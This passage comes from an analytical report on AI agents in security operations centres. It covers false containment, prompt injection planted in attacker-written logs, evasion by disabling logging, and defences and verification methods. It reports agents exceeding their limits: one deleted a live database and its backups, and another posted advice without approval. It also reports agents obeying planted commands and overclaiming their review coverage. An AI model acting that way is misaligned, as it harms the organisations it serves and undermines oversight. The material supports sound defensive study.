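OpenSec has one author, and 40 episodes per model leave a wide margin of error. Sonnet 4.5's 45% wrong-action rate is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 60%. The paper's 3 February text reports that Sonnet 4.5 took containment action in 85% of episodes and a wrong action in 72%, but the updated post gives 62.5% and 45%, with no explanation for the difference. The paper counts 40 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty used, while the post lists 20, so some episodes may have repeated a scenario.

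The setup may have encouraged hasty actions. Barnes's prompt listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it. According to the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), each response could be no longer than 600 tokens, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no separate reasoning before answering. A commercial product would probably allow more reasoning and might block some actions. Newer models from the same developers have since replaced all eight.

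No human analysts took the test either, so we can't tell whether they would have acted on fewer wrong targets under the same pressure. OpenSec gives the same penalty for isolating any wrong machine, so its rates can't be converted into costs. The results do show that early-2026 models, given these tools and no further checks, often disrupted something healthy while responding to a real attack, but they are too unstable to predict how often a particular product would do so.

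### When automatic security tools have harmed their owners

The threshold rule applies to each alert separately, but automatic tools often make the same mistake on many machines at once. If a faulty detection isolates a thousand laptops, the cost is much more than a thousand times $200, because the employees who would have filled in for each other are also without laptops.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that made its software mistake svchost.exe, a file Windows needs in order to run, for a virus and quarantine it. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reported that affected computers, including some in American police departments and hospitals, restarted repeatedly and lost network access. US-CERT's alert *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) linked the problem to Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

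McAfee withdrew the update and released a correct one, but the disconnected machines couldn't receive it. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that McAfee's central management program had apparently helped spread the faulty update through companies, and couldn't reverse it because the machines were disconnected. McAfee estimated, in eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, that the fault affected only 0.5% of its corporate customers, but within one of those companies it could hit every computer with that version of Windows on the same day. Quarantining a file is normally among the mildest forms of containment and easy to undo, but in this case it was harmful and hard to undo.

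In April 2025, Microsoft mistakenly locked people out of accounts on Entra ID, its sign-in service for organisations. Microsoft said it had been recording some users' short-lived session tokens, which it should not have kept. When it cancelled the tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) is a first-hand report by one of the people locked out. The author's audit log shows a Microsoft component acting on the account at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Entra then listed the account as at risk, and the author could not sign in to Teams until they reset the password. Microsoft dated the alerts to 20 April, but the log is probably better evidence.

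Other administrators had several blocked accounts. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes one who had about half a dozen, with little in common and no suspicious sign-ins. Another received an error code for a conditional access policy, a rule that customers can set to control who may sign in. So in at least some cases, a customer's own rule probably locked users out in response to a false alert from Microsoft. Microsoft confirmed to TechRadar that it had generated the alerts by mistake. An agent that disables accounts based on another product's alerts would be exposed to the same kind of error.

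A similar mistake in 2026 began with a real attack. Thieves obtained code-signing certificates from DigiCert, which issues certificates that computers use to decide which software and websites to trust. Microsoft hurried to add a detection for the stolen certificates to its Defender antivirus. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the detection, released on 30 April, was too broad. It flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows machines. Some organisations believed the alert and rebuilt whole systems. DigiCert's own account, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), said that customers needed only to update Defender. For the organisations that rebuilt, this work probably cost more than the automatic removal of the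 certificates, so an estimate of *W* should include what people are likely to do in response to a wrong verdict.

None of these three tools was a language-model agent. An agent might avoid some of these errors, for example by checking why hundreds of machines had suddenly reported a virus in the same Windows file. But many customers' agents run on the same model and read the same alerts, so they can also make the same mistake for many customers at once.

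Public reports of a SOC agent containing the wrong target are hard to find. Their scarcity is weak evidence of how often it happens, because companies can usually keep such mistakes private and many SOCs still have people review every verdict. The closest cases from 2026 involve agents doing other work. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an in-house agent that posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum without approval from the engineer using it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. The agent made no technical change itself, but Meta's spokesperson conceded that further checks would have prevented the exposure.

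The other case shows the damage a wrong action can do when there is no way to undo it. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the public account of Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume it assumed belonged to that environment. The volume held the company's live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

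PocketOS used Railway, the company that Google later suspended by mistake. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent by software, including the agent's, took effect immediately and customers could not undo them. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions sent by software. Quarantine similarly lets a SOC restore a suspicious file, provided that the machine can still receive the command.

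## Attackers who write the evidence the agent reads

The faulty McAfee update and Microsoft's false alerts made security tools harm their owners by accident. An attacker can cause the same kind of mistake on purpose, because attackers write much of what a SOC agent reads. A web server's log records the page a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. Attackers choose both, along with file names, the usernames they type at a sign-in page and the text of phishing emails.

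A SOC agent can't skip text written by an attacker, because that text is the evidence it has to examine. Many other programs built on language models can avoid some hostile text, for example by reading only approved websites. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the attacker also needs no separate way to deliver the text. A request that probes a website for a weakness goes into the log anyway, and it can carry a message for the model.

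Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one run of text. Xu and colleagues call the failure to keep the two apart "instruction boundary collapse". A SOC also needs defences against ordinary lies. If a thief writes from Hanna's account that she is in Lisbon this week, the message contains no instruction, and it could fool an analyst as easily as an agent.

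### Three aims, tried on Hanna's account

The thief in Hanna's mailbox wants the agent to dismiss the alert. The thief chose the forwarding rule's name and the text identifying the browser, both of which the agent may read. Either could include a false claim that the IT department had approved the activity. But the thief could not change the record of Hanna's laptop signing in from Manchester 47 minutes earlier, or the ownership of the Lisbon address, and both contradict the claim. Emailing Hanna to ask whether she is travelling would be a poor check, because the thief reads her mail and could reply.

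Another attacker might want the agent to cause an outage. If the planted evidence pointed to the address of the company's own VPN, an agent that blocked it would cut off everyone working from home. This can also work without prompt injection. A burst of suspicious sign-ins to every account in the accounts payable team might lead an agent to disable them all on the day the company pays its suppliers.

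The threshold rule for acting before a review is less reliable when attackers can provoke containment. Planted evidence raises the agent's estimate of the probability that a healthy machine is under attack, and an attacker will pick a machine whose mistaken containment would do a lot of harm.

An intruder can also prevent evidence from being recorded. In ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE notes that an intruder with enough permissions can turn off the logging of mail activity for a single Office 365 user (*Disable or Modify Tools*, 2026, sub-entry on cloud logs). Hanna's thief would need an administrator's rights, which a session stolen from accounts payable doesn't normally give. With those rights, the thief could make the agent's fourth query, the one that exposed the forwarding rule, return nothing. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed most attacks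 after finding no records, so turning off logging might help the thief more than planting text.

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, lists two further effects of hostile logs: decoy investigations, which waste the agent's effort, and denial of analysis, which stops the agent from reaching any conclusion. A model that refuses a task on safety grounds also causes denial of analysis, even when nobody planned it.

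### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang measured four kinds of planted text. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The logs were synthetic, and each percentage below is based on 120 malicious logs. The planted text succeeded if the model labelled the log benign, omitted or played down the attack in a summary, or recommended no action. "Fixed answers" means that the prompt included a warning about untrusted text and that software limited the model's output to a few prepared answers.

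| Planted text | Label: no defence | Label: fixed answers | Summary: no defence | Summary: fixed answers | Advice: no defence | Advice: fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order to ignore instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% | 34% | 20% |
| Imitation of trusted output, such as an analyst's note | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% | 39% | 10% |
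| Order made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plain orders rarely worked, so a vendor who tests only those will conclude that its agent is safe. Crude deception can backfire. In the first phase of Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception*, exaggerated safety claims inside malicious code made most of the weaker models more likely to flag it. Text that resembled normal SOC material worked much better in both Pandey and Bhujang's test and Barnes's containment test.

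Pandey and Bhujang report that fixed answers cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes two kinds of text that almost never worked and that a competent attacker would not use. An attacker who picked the best kind for each task would still succeed 20% to 38% of the time.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks spread over several entries, which defeat filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

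How much that 8.4% matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker hiding an attack that raises three separate alerts has to fool the agent three times, which would happen about once in 1,700 attempts if the tries were independent. Provoking one wrong containment takes only one success, and ten independent tries would give a 58% chance of that. Real tries are not independent, since text that fools a model once will probably fool it again. A SIEM that groups the three alerts into one case also leaves the attacker only one verdict to change. Even so, leftover vulnerability of this size is probably more dangerous in an agent that can act than in one that only sorts alerts.

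*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents for cloud systems. Like SOC agents, they read logs and had tools to make changes. Shah gave each model 32 hostile log entries and similar records, five times each, and intercepted every command before it ran. Llama 3.3 70B issued the command planted in the record in 86.2% of its 160 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt told the models only to investigate and report, Llama still issued the command in 30% of trials, but every other model did so in less than 2%.

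Sonnet 4.6's rate was zero, but in 19.4% of the trials with hostile text it issued some other command that Shah's filter classed as dangerous. It did so in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the hostile text probably influenced it. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of the hostile trials and 18% of the harmless ones, so its figure reflects a general tendency to issue such commands rather than an effect of the attack. Opus 4.6 also followed planted text far more often in Barnes's test than in Shah's, so a low rate in one test does not show that a model is safe in another.

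Models are more vulnerable when they read only a few records. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 runs on five small open models, with an overall attack success rate of 16.1%. The rate was 60.4% when one of ten log entries was hostile. It fell to zero with one hostile entry in a hundred, because the search step never passed that entry to the model. The ten-entry result is closer to an investigation like Hanna's, which involves few records. Larger models might resist better.

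Provoked containment has been tested far less. Nguyen attacked a working detection system in which a language model read the logs and controlled the firewall. The attacks succeeded in three of eight scenarios, and in one of them the system blocked its own network gateway, the device that connects the network to the outside. The study covers one model and one installation, so it shows the attack is possible but not how often it would work elsewhere.

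Researchers have shown similar weaknesses in commercial products. LevelBlue, a security company, demonstrated injection through Windows event logs in a Microsoft product, and Microsoft judged the problem too minor for an immediate fix. According to SC Media, the company Tenet presented an attack called GhostJacking at DEF CON 34 against agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Researchers have also observed injection aimed at AI-based security analysis, according to a Black Hat Asia 2026 presentation that raises the question of how realistic the threat is for SOCs. There is no good estimate of how common such attacks are.

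### Tracing evidence to its source

A SOC can mark each item with its source to show the agent which text a stranger could have written. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, the model labelled logs with tags around each field and a warning that the contents were untrusted. These measures cut the success rate of attacks that claimed false authority from 68% to 15%, but text that imitated trusted output still spoiled 75% of summaries. Commercial filters are not a reliable substitute. In Shah's test, Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of 32 hostile records and Google's Model Armor caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log.

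Marking works better if ordinary software enforces it. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the evidence for it comes from an untrusted field. In ten invented cases with planted text, eight attacks succeeded without this check and none succeeded with it. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that an agent with no protection broke the rules in only 22% of hostile cases. The 15 hostile cases included these ten, so eight successes would make the rate at least 53%.

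Agent-Lock's published example rule also has a gap, because it takes the source from the agent's own request, so a hijacked agent could name a trusted source. To close it, the software would have to open the cited record itself and check that it supports the action. Nguyen's defence is stricter about the target, requiring every detail of an action, such as the address to block, to come from a trusted field and never from the model's free text. Combined with other protections, this cut successful attacks from three in eight to none. An attacker who really had used a shared company address could still get it blocked, because the trusted field would correctly record it.

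Requiring corroboration from a source the attacker can't write to helps against lies as well as injection. Two log entries that agree are not enough if the attacker wrote both, as Karanjai and colleagues show with their split attacks. Which sources are independent depends on what access the attacker already has. An attacker who has stolen Hanna's session can forge an entry in her calendar but probably not a booking in the company's travel system, while one with administrator rights may be able to forge both.

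Dismissals need this check as much as containment does. For *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON poster, Wilson built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence at a time. Altering one attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning still sounded coherent, so an analyst who read only the explanation might not notice. Wilson recommends monitoring for silent closures first. Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields behind any benign verdict. Software could then keep an alert open if its benign verdict rested only on fields the attacker wrote, though people would have to review more harmless alerts.

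### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The Emerging Evaluations Project describes a design from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, in which one model reads untrusted text and another controls the tools. The second model never receives the raw log, so planted text can't reach it directly, but it still depends on what the first model passes on. Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt in Pandey and Bhujang's test, so the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built, whose Verdict role receives only a summary, would have this weakness. Passing on only fixed fields, such as an account, an address and a time, would keep planted sentences out, but the first model could still choose the wrong address or omit the relevant one.

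Fixed limits on actions hold even when every model in the system is wrong. Agent-Lock never lets an agent isolate or shut down a machine in the most critical group, such as a domain controller, and it treats any machine missing from the company's register as critical. It also brings in a person if the agent takes more than three moderately risky actions within a minute. Addington tested only the checks on single actions, using 50 invented incidents. Those checks blocked 6% of valid responses, a modest drawback if that rate holds up in practice.

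These limits work only if the register is correct. They also protect an intruder who has already reached a domain controller, so somebody has to be available to respond there. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) goes further, recommending read-only access for agents that read logs and alerts. That would prevent an agent from blocking the company's VPN, though it could still mislead an analyst about Hanna's mailbox.

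### When the logs go quiet

None of these checks helps if the record doesn't exist. MITRE's entry on disabling security tools lists many groups and malicious programs that stop or alter them. The hacking group Salt Typhoon, for example, turned off logging and the forwarding of logs to central collectors. MITRE advises checking regularly that every machine expected to report still does, and treats an abnormal absence of telemetry as a sign of attack. The sign is stronger if the logs stop just after someone runs commands with administrator rights.

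An agent can use this advice only if it can tell a system with no activity from one whose logging has been stopped. The SIEM could include in every search result the time the log source last sent a record. If Hanna's mailbox log had been silent since 9:43 while her colleagues' logs continued, the agent would have a reason to escalate.

Laptops also go silent when their owners close them, so an agent that treated every gap as an attack would raise many more false alarms. Silence is more suspicious on a server that should never stop reporting, or on one mailbox among hundreds. Partial silence is the hardest to notice. MITRE describes a tool that the group APT5 used to suppress only certain log events, and a machine with such a tool could keep reporting on time. A SOC can look for such gaps by regularly performing a harmless action that should be logged and checking that the record arrives,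 but this would miss an intruder who suppresses only other kinds of event.

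## Checking an agent's conclusion before anyone relies on it

An agent can truthfully report that it found nothing suspicious in the logs of a user's mailbox and still be wrong to close the alert, because an intruder may have switched off the logging. Checking a report therefore includes checking whether the relevant activity was logged, as well as whether the agent's statements are true.

### What "verified" means

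A verified conclusion meets three conditions:

- A reader can trace each factual claim to a stored record.
- The agent searched widely enough to support the conclusion.
- The conclusion follows from the claims.

The claims in the agent's report on Hanna's account could be traceable even if the agent searched too narrowly. Suppose the agent reports that a session from Lisbon created the forwarding rule, that no other account used the Lisbon address, and that the thief will be shut out once the company ends the sessions, resets the password and deletes the rule. The stored query results support the first two claims. But the agent never listed the outside apps with access to the mailbox, so it had no basis for saying the thief would be shut out.

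How widely an agent has to search depends on what it concludes. The forwarding rule and the Lisbon session are nearly enough to call the alert malicious. The agent has to check every way back in before it says the attacker no longer has access, and it has to check whatever an attacker would probably have touched before it calls an alert benign. A reviewer can ask which record would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the agent looked for it.

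An agent can also find the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion, for example that Hanna is stealing the invoices because her account created the rule. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark of simulated insider threats, all ten models recognised a phone-based attack on an employee, but only two concluded that the account holder was the victim rather than the culprit.

Unsupported claims may be common. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) split six reports, written by three models on two cases, into 612 claims and excluded 17. Of the remaining 595, the evidence supported 424 (71%), did not support 163 (27%) and contradicted only four. A reviewer who looked only for contradictions would have passed nearly all the bad claims. In one case, the models reported findings even though the evidence contained nothing reportable. Six reports on phone evidence can't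 establish how often SOC agents make unsupported claims.

Even a correct claim needs recorded support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) argues that an investigator who correctly guesses which record an agent relied on still can't show it from the saved log of the agent's actions. Agreement among several readers doesn't show it either.

### Stated confidence and persuasive explanations

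A confidence of 95% reported by a model adds no evidence about the alert. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained small models to triage alerts from a simulated company network. Every training example gave a confidence of 0.9, and the trained models output 0.9 with every answer, right or wrong. One model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about types of attack that were missing from its training. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 to close an alert would have prevented none of these mistakes.

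A good explanation is weak evidence too, because it may leave out what actually led the model to its verdict. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) tries to remove this gap when judging whether programs are malicious. The model lists separate claims about a program, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula turns them into a verdict, so anyone can see exactly how each claim affected the result. Choi recalculated 9,456 stored verdicts from their claims and got the same answer every time.

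This transparency reduced accuracy. All six models did 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points better when Choi asked them directly for a verdict. Removing telltale details such as known bad addresses from the evidence cut recall by 29.2 points with the formula and by 10.0 without it. Choi set the formula's weights by hand, so a better formula might narrow the gap. Until then, a SOC may be better off letting the model judge directly and checking the claims in its report separately.

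### Asking the same model to check itself

The easiest check to add is a second prompt asking the model to review its own work. Tsegai and colleagues tested five standard designs on ALERT-BENCH, and two of them do this. In Self-Refine the model criticises its own conclusion, and in Chain-of-Verification it answers its own checking questions. The counts show that these reviews made the results worse.

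| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by the review | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Right verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before the review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after the review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

The Self-Refine review raised the number of harmless alerts escalated from 8 to 65. The Chain-of-Verification review reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67, which is a much worse error for a SOC.

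In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine fetched no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. Part of the damage also came from reviewing verdicts that were mostly right already. The published scores imply that about 117 verdicts were wrong and 1,130 were right before the review. Self-Refine corrected 14% of the wrong ones and made 7% of the right ones wrong. It was twice as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, but there were almost ten times as many right ones, so it introduced more errors than it corrected.

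Having a model review its own answers can help when many of its first answers are wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on general questions. Self-review raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics by 25.5 points, even though it made 19.1% of the model's originally correct answers wrong.

A stronger model isn't necessarily better at finding its own mistakes. Li (2026) found in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on mathematics problems, while the more accurate DeepSeek corrected 16.7%. DeepSeek made only about 30 errors, so its rate is uncertain. Li suggests that strong models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to correct.

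The model may also overlook errors because they are in its own text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which models often failed to correct errors in their own output, but corrected the same errors when the text appeared to come from someone else. This suggests giving the review to a model that has not seen the original reasoning.

### How AIDA separates the investigation from the review

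Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to these results. It splits the work between an investigator, a challenger and a judge. All three can run on the same model, but each has its own instructions and sees only part of the case.

1. The investigator reads the alert and requests up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and adds the results to a log that no agent can overwrite. The log distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
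2. The investigator commits to a verdict, citing records and stating its confidence. If it has used all five searches, it has to commit on the evidence it has.
3. The challenger receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the log, then looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or for missing information that could change it. It may also agree.
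4. The judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or names the missing evidence and sends the investigator back, for at most three rounds in all.

The judge needs stronger support to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It must have concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate, but that evidence may be in the alert itself. It can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself. With these rules, AIDA made an average of 4.79 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation, whereas the standard designs made about the same number before each.

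In one case from the test, an alert fired when the user rebecca.blake signed in to her mail from an address inside the company. The investigator found seven successful logins from that address within three minutes. It decided that a script was using a stolen account and called the alert malicious, with a confidence of 0.95. The challenger pointed out that the log showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge agreed and correctly closed the alert as harmless.

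The investigator cited real records but concluded more than they supported. The argument for closing the case was only moderately strong, though, because an intruder using the employee's own computer and a stolen password could have left the same seven logins. The judge relied on the account's surrounding history to dismiss the case, so the dismissal could be wrong if the search of that history missed something.

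### What AIDA's results show

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.958, compared with 0.744 for the best standard design. Its precision was 94.8% and its recall was 96.9%, so it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification.

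AIDA needlessly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in a sample where attacks made up 18.0% of alerts. If attacks made up only 1% of a SOC's alerts and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, a little under half of its escalations would be correct. That would be far better than the 3.6% calculated for Amazon's agent, but the harmless alerts in this sample were unusually easy to tell from attacks. AIDA's seven misses included all three alerts about scanning for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights.

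AIDA's low rate of missed attacks came from the investigator's searches and instructions, not from the judge's review. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. It never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed. With GPT-4.1, the judge never sent a case back for a second round, so the main test provides little evidence about whether doing so helps.

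Tsegai and colleagues removed parts of AIDA in a smaller test with 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts escalated | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
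| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the judge from the full system lowered F1 by more than chance would easily explain. Adding the challenger to the investigator and judge raised F1 by only 0.006, which is not statistically significant, and more than doubled token use. The full system's gain of 0.035 over the investigator alone could also be due to chance. A SOC that wants to save money could reasonably start without the challenger, though a test with more than these 54 attacks might show a benefit.

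The choice of model mattered much more. On the same 300 alerts, the full AIDA system scored an F1 of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, 0.777 with Gemma4 31B, 0.717 with GPT-OSS 120B, 0.656 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best of these five open models was one of the two smallest. With Llama 3.1 8B, extra rounds corrected 18 wrong verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong. A buyer who hears that a product has an independent reviewer should therefore ask for results with the model the product uses.

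On a second simulated network, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. In the one it missed, an attacker was guessing the addresses of hidden web pages. The investigator searched for one guessed address, which appeared only once, so it found only the original alert. The challenger and the judge accepted the dismissal because they saw the same incomplete evidence. A search for the attacker's network address might have revealed the other guesses.

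### Checks that cost less

Ordinary software can confirm that every record quoted in a report exists and contains what the agent claims. This check catches invented evidence with little effort, but a bad verdict can still pass it. In Canale's main test, the models never cited an event missing from the evidence, yet they closed so many alerts that 31% to 44% of the attacks detected by earlier stages had no alert left.

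Software can also rerun the agent's saved queries. This reveals a summary that misstates the results, or a failed query that the agent mistook for one with no results. Records sometimes reach the SIEM late, so a different result does not prove that the agent made a mistake. Rerunning the query for the single web address would have returned the same lone alert, because the query was too narrow. A checker has to run a broader search to find that kind of error.

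*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a model that judges a finding from the written report may be biased by that report. The researchers therefore had an agent test suspected software flaws against the code itself, where possible by running an attack in an isolated environment.

Another check is to investigate the same alert several times. Choi ran three models ten times on each of 59 programs. The verdict was identical in all ten runs for 36.7% to 93.1% of the programs, depending on the model, the type of program and the method. Some changes were only between "suspicious" and "malicious". But when Choi asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly about 30 Windows programs, its verdicts on 9 of them included both alerts and non-alerts.

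Agents have more opportunities to vary because they make many choices in a row. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that two runs match throughout. If each of *L* choices has at most a probability *κ* of coming out the same way again, the limit is *κ*^*L*. With 20 choices and a *κ* of 95%, that is 36%. If ordinary software makes ten of those choices, the limit rises to 60%. Runs that take different routes can still reach the same verdict, so verdicts should vary less than the routes do.

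Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, doesn't remove the variation between an agent's runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that one coding agent's success rate ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over ten evaluations with the temperature at zero.

If an agent's verdict changes between runs, that is a good reason to escalate the alert. Getting the same verdict again is weaker evidence, because an agent can repeat the same mistake. Canale's repeat run gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts, even though many of the models' closures were wrong. Repeating every investigation also multiplies the cost, so a SOC might repeat only a sample, or only those where the agent dismissed an alert on one of its most important machines.

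### Comparing confidence with outcomes

A SOC can check an agent's stated confidence by grouping past verdicts by confidence level and measuring how often each group was right. Suppose an agent stated 95% confidence on 100 verdicts and got 80 right, then stated 60% on another 100 and got 60 right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the average gap, known as the expected calibration error, is 7.5 points.

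An agent can have a low calibration error and still be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If 99% of alerts are harmless, an agent that closes every alert with 99% confidence has no calibration error but misses every attack. A SOC therefore also has to check whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

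Agents tend to be overconfident. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), confidence exceeded the actual success rate with all three methods tested, but it still helped to rank the agents' actions. This supports using confidence to choose which verdicts to check first, and correcting the numbers against past results before treating them as probabilities. Canale found some benefit in letting a model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. The rule kept 6 of the 17 attacks that one Gemini model would otherwise have removed from the queue, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. The test does not show how much of this effect came from the confidence requirement.

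A SOC learns the outcomes of escalated alerts from the people who investigate them. To find out whether dismissals were correct, it needs to stage attacks or recheck closed alerts, the same methods used to measure recall.

### Grading reports with a language model

A SOC that handles thousands of alerts may want a model to grade the reports as well. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) describes a grader called MESSALA. The researchers, who work at Panasonic, drew up a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. It includes whether a report gives its evidence, describes the investigation well enough for an outsider to review, and recommends concrete next steps. The researchers report that MESSALA matched experienced practitioners' ratings better than existing model-based methods did.

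MESSALA checks the report but not the underlying logs. It can detect that a report cites no evidence, but it can't verify whether the cited records exist or whether the agent overlooked an app in Hanna's mailbox. This makes it better suited to improving how reports are written than to deciding whether an alert is safe to close.

Graders can also mistake a restatement of the alert for an investigation. To counter this, Begimher and colleagues told the grader in Amazon's test to assume that no security activity had occurred until the report gave concrete evidence of it. That is sensible for claims about an attack, but for a benign verdict the grader should assume the opposite, because otherwise a report that found nothing would pass by default.

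A grader can also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models that compared pairs of answers reversed about 14% of their judgements when nothing had changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

A narrow question may produce more consistent grades. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines 774 runs in which an agent had reviewed only part of its material. Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage, and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of the runs. But the researchers already knew that each review was incomplete. A SOC would first have to find out whether a review was incomplete by comparing the agent's saved queries with a list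 of the records that the conclusion requires.

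## When an agent may act without asking, and who answers for it

A company that trusts its agent's verdicts still has to decide which actions the agent may take without approval, and who is responsible when one goes wrong. The right amount of autonomy depends on the action, though vendors often call a whole product "autonomous".

### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles to the SOC. According to Vectra AI, *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* published it on 30 July 2026.

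| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Nothing | Read the logs, investigate every alert and carry out every action |
| 1: assisted | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
| 2: semi-autonomous | Prepares an action, such as isolating a server, and waits | Approve or reject it |
| 3: conditionally autonomous | Carries out defined actions, such as removing phishing emails, and asks for help with unfamiliar cases | Watch, review from time to time and step in when needed |
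| 4: fully autonomous | Hunts for threats, contains attacks, restores systems and updates its own detection models | Audit decisions and set policy |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3, where people stop approving actions beforehand and instead supervise them afterwards. People in the trade call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. Mohsin and colleagues label level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", although nobody approves its routine actions. A buyer who hears the phrase should ask whether the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts.

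Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy an AI should have:

*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

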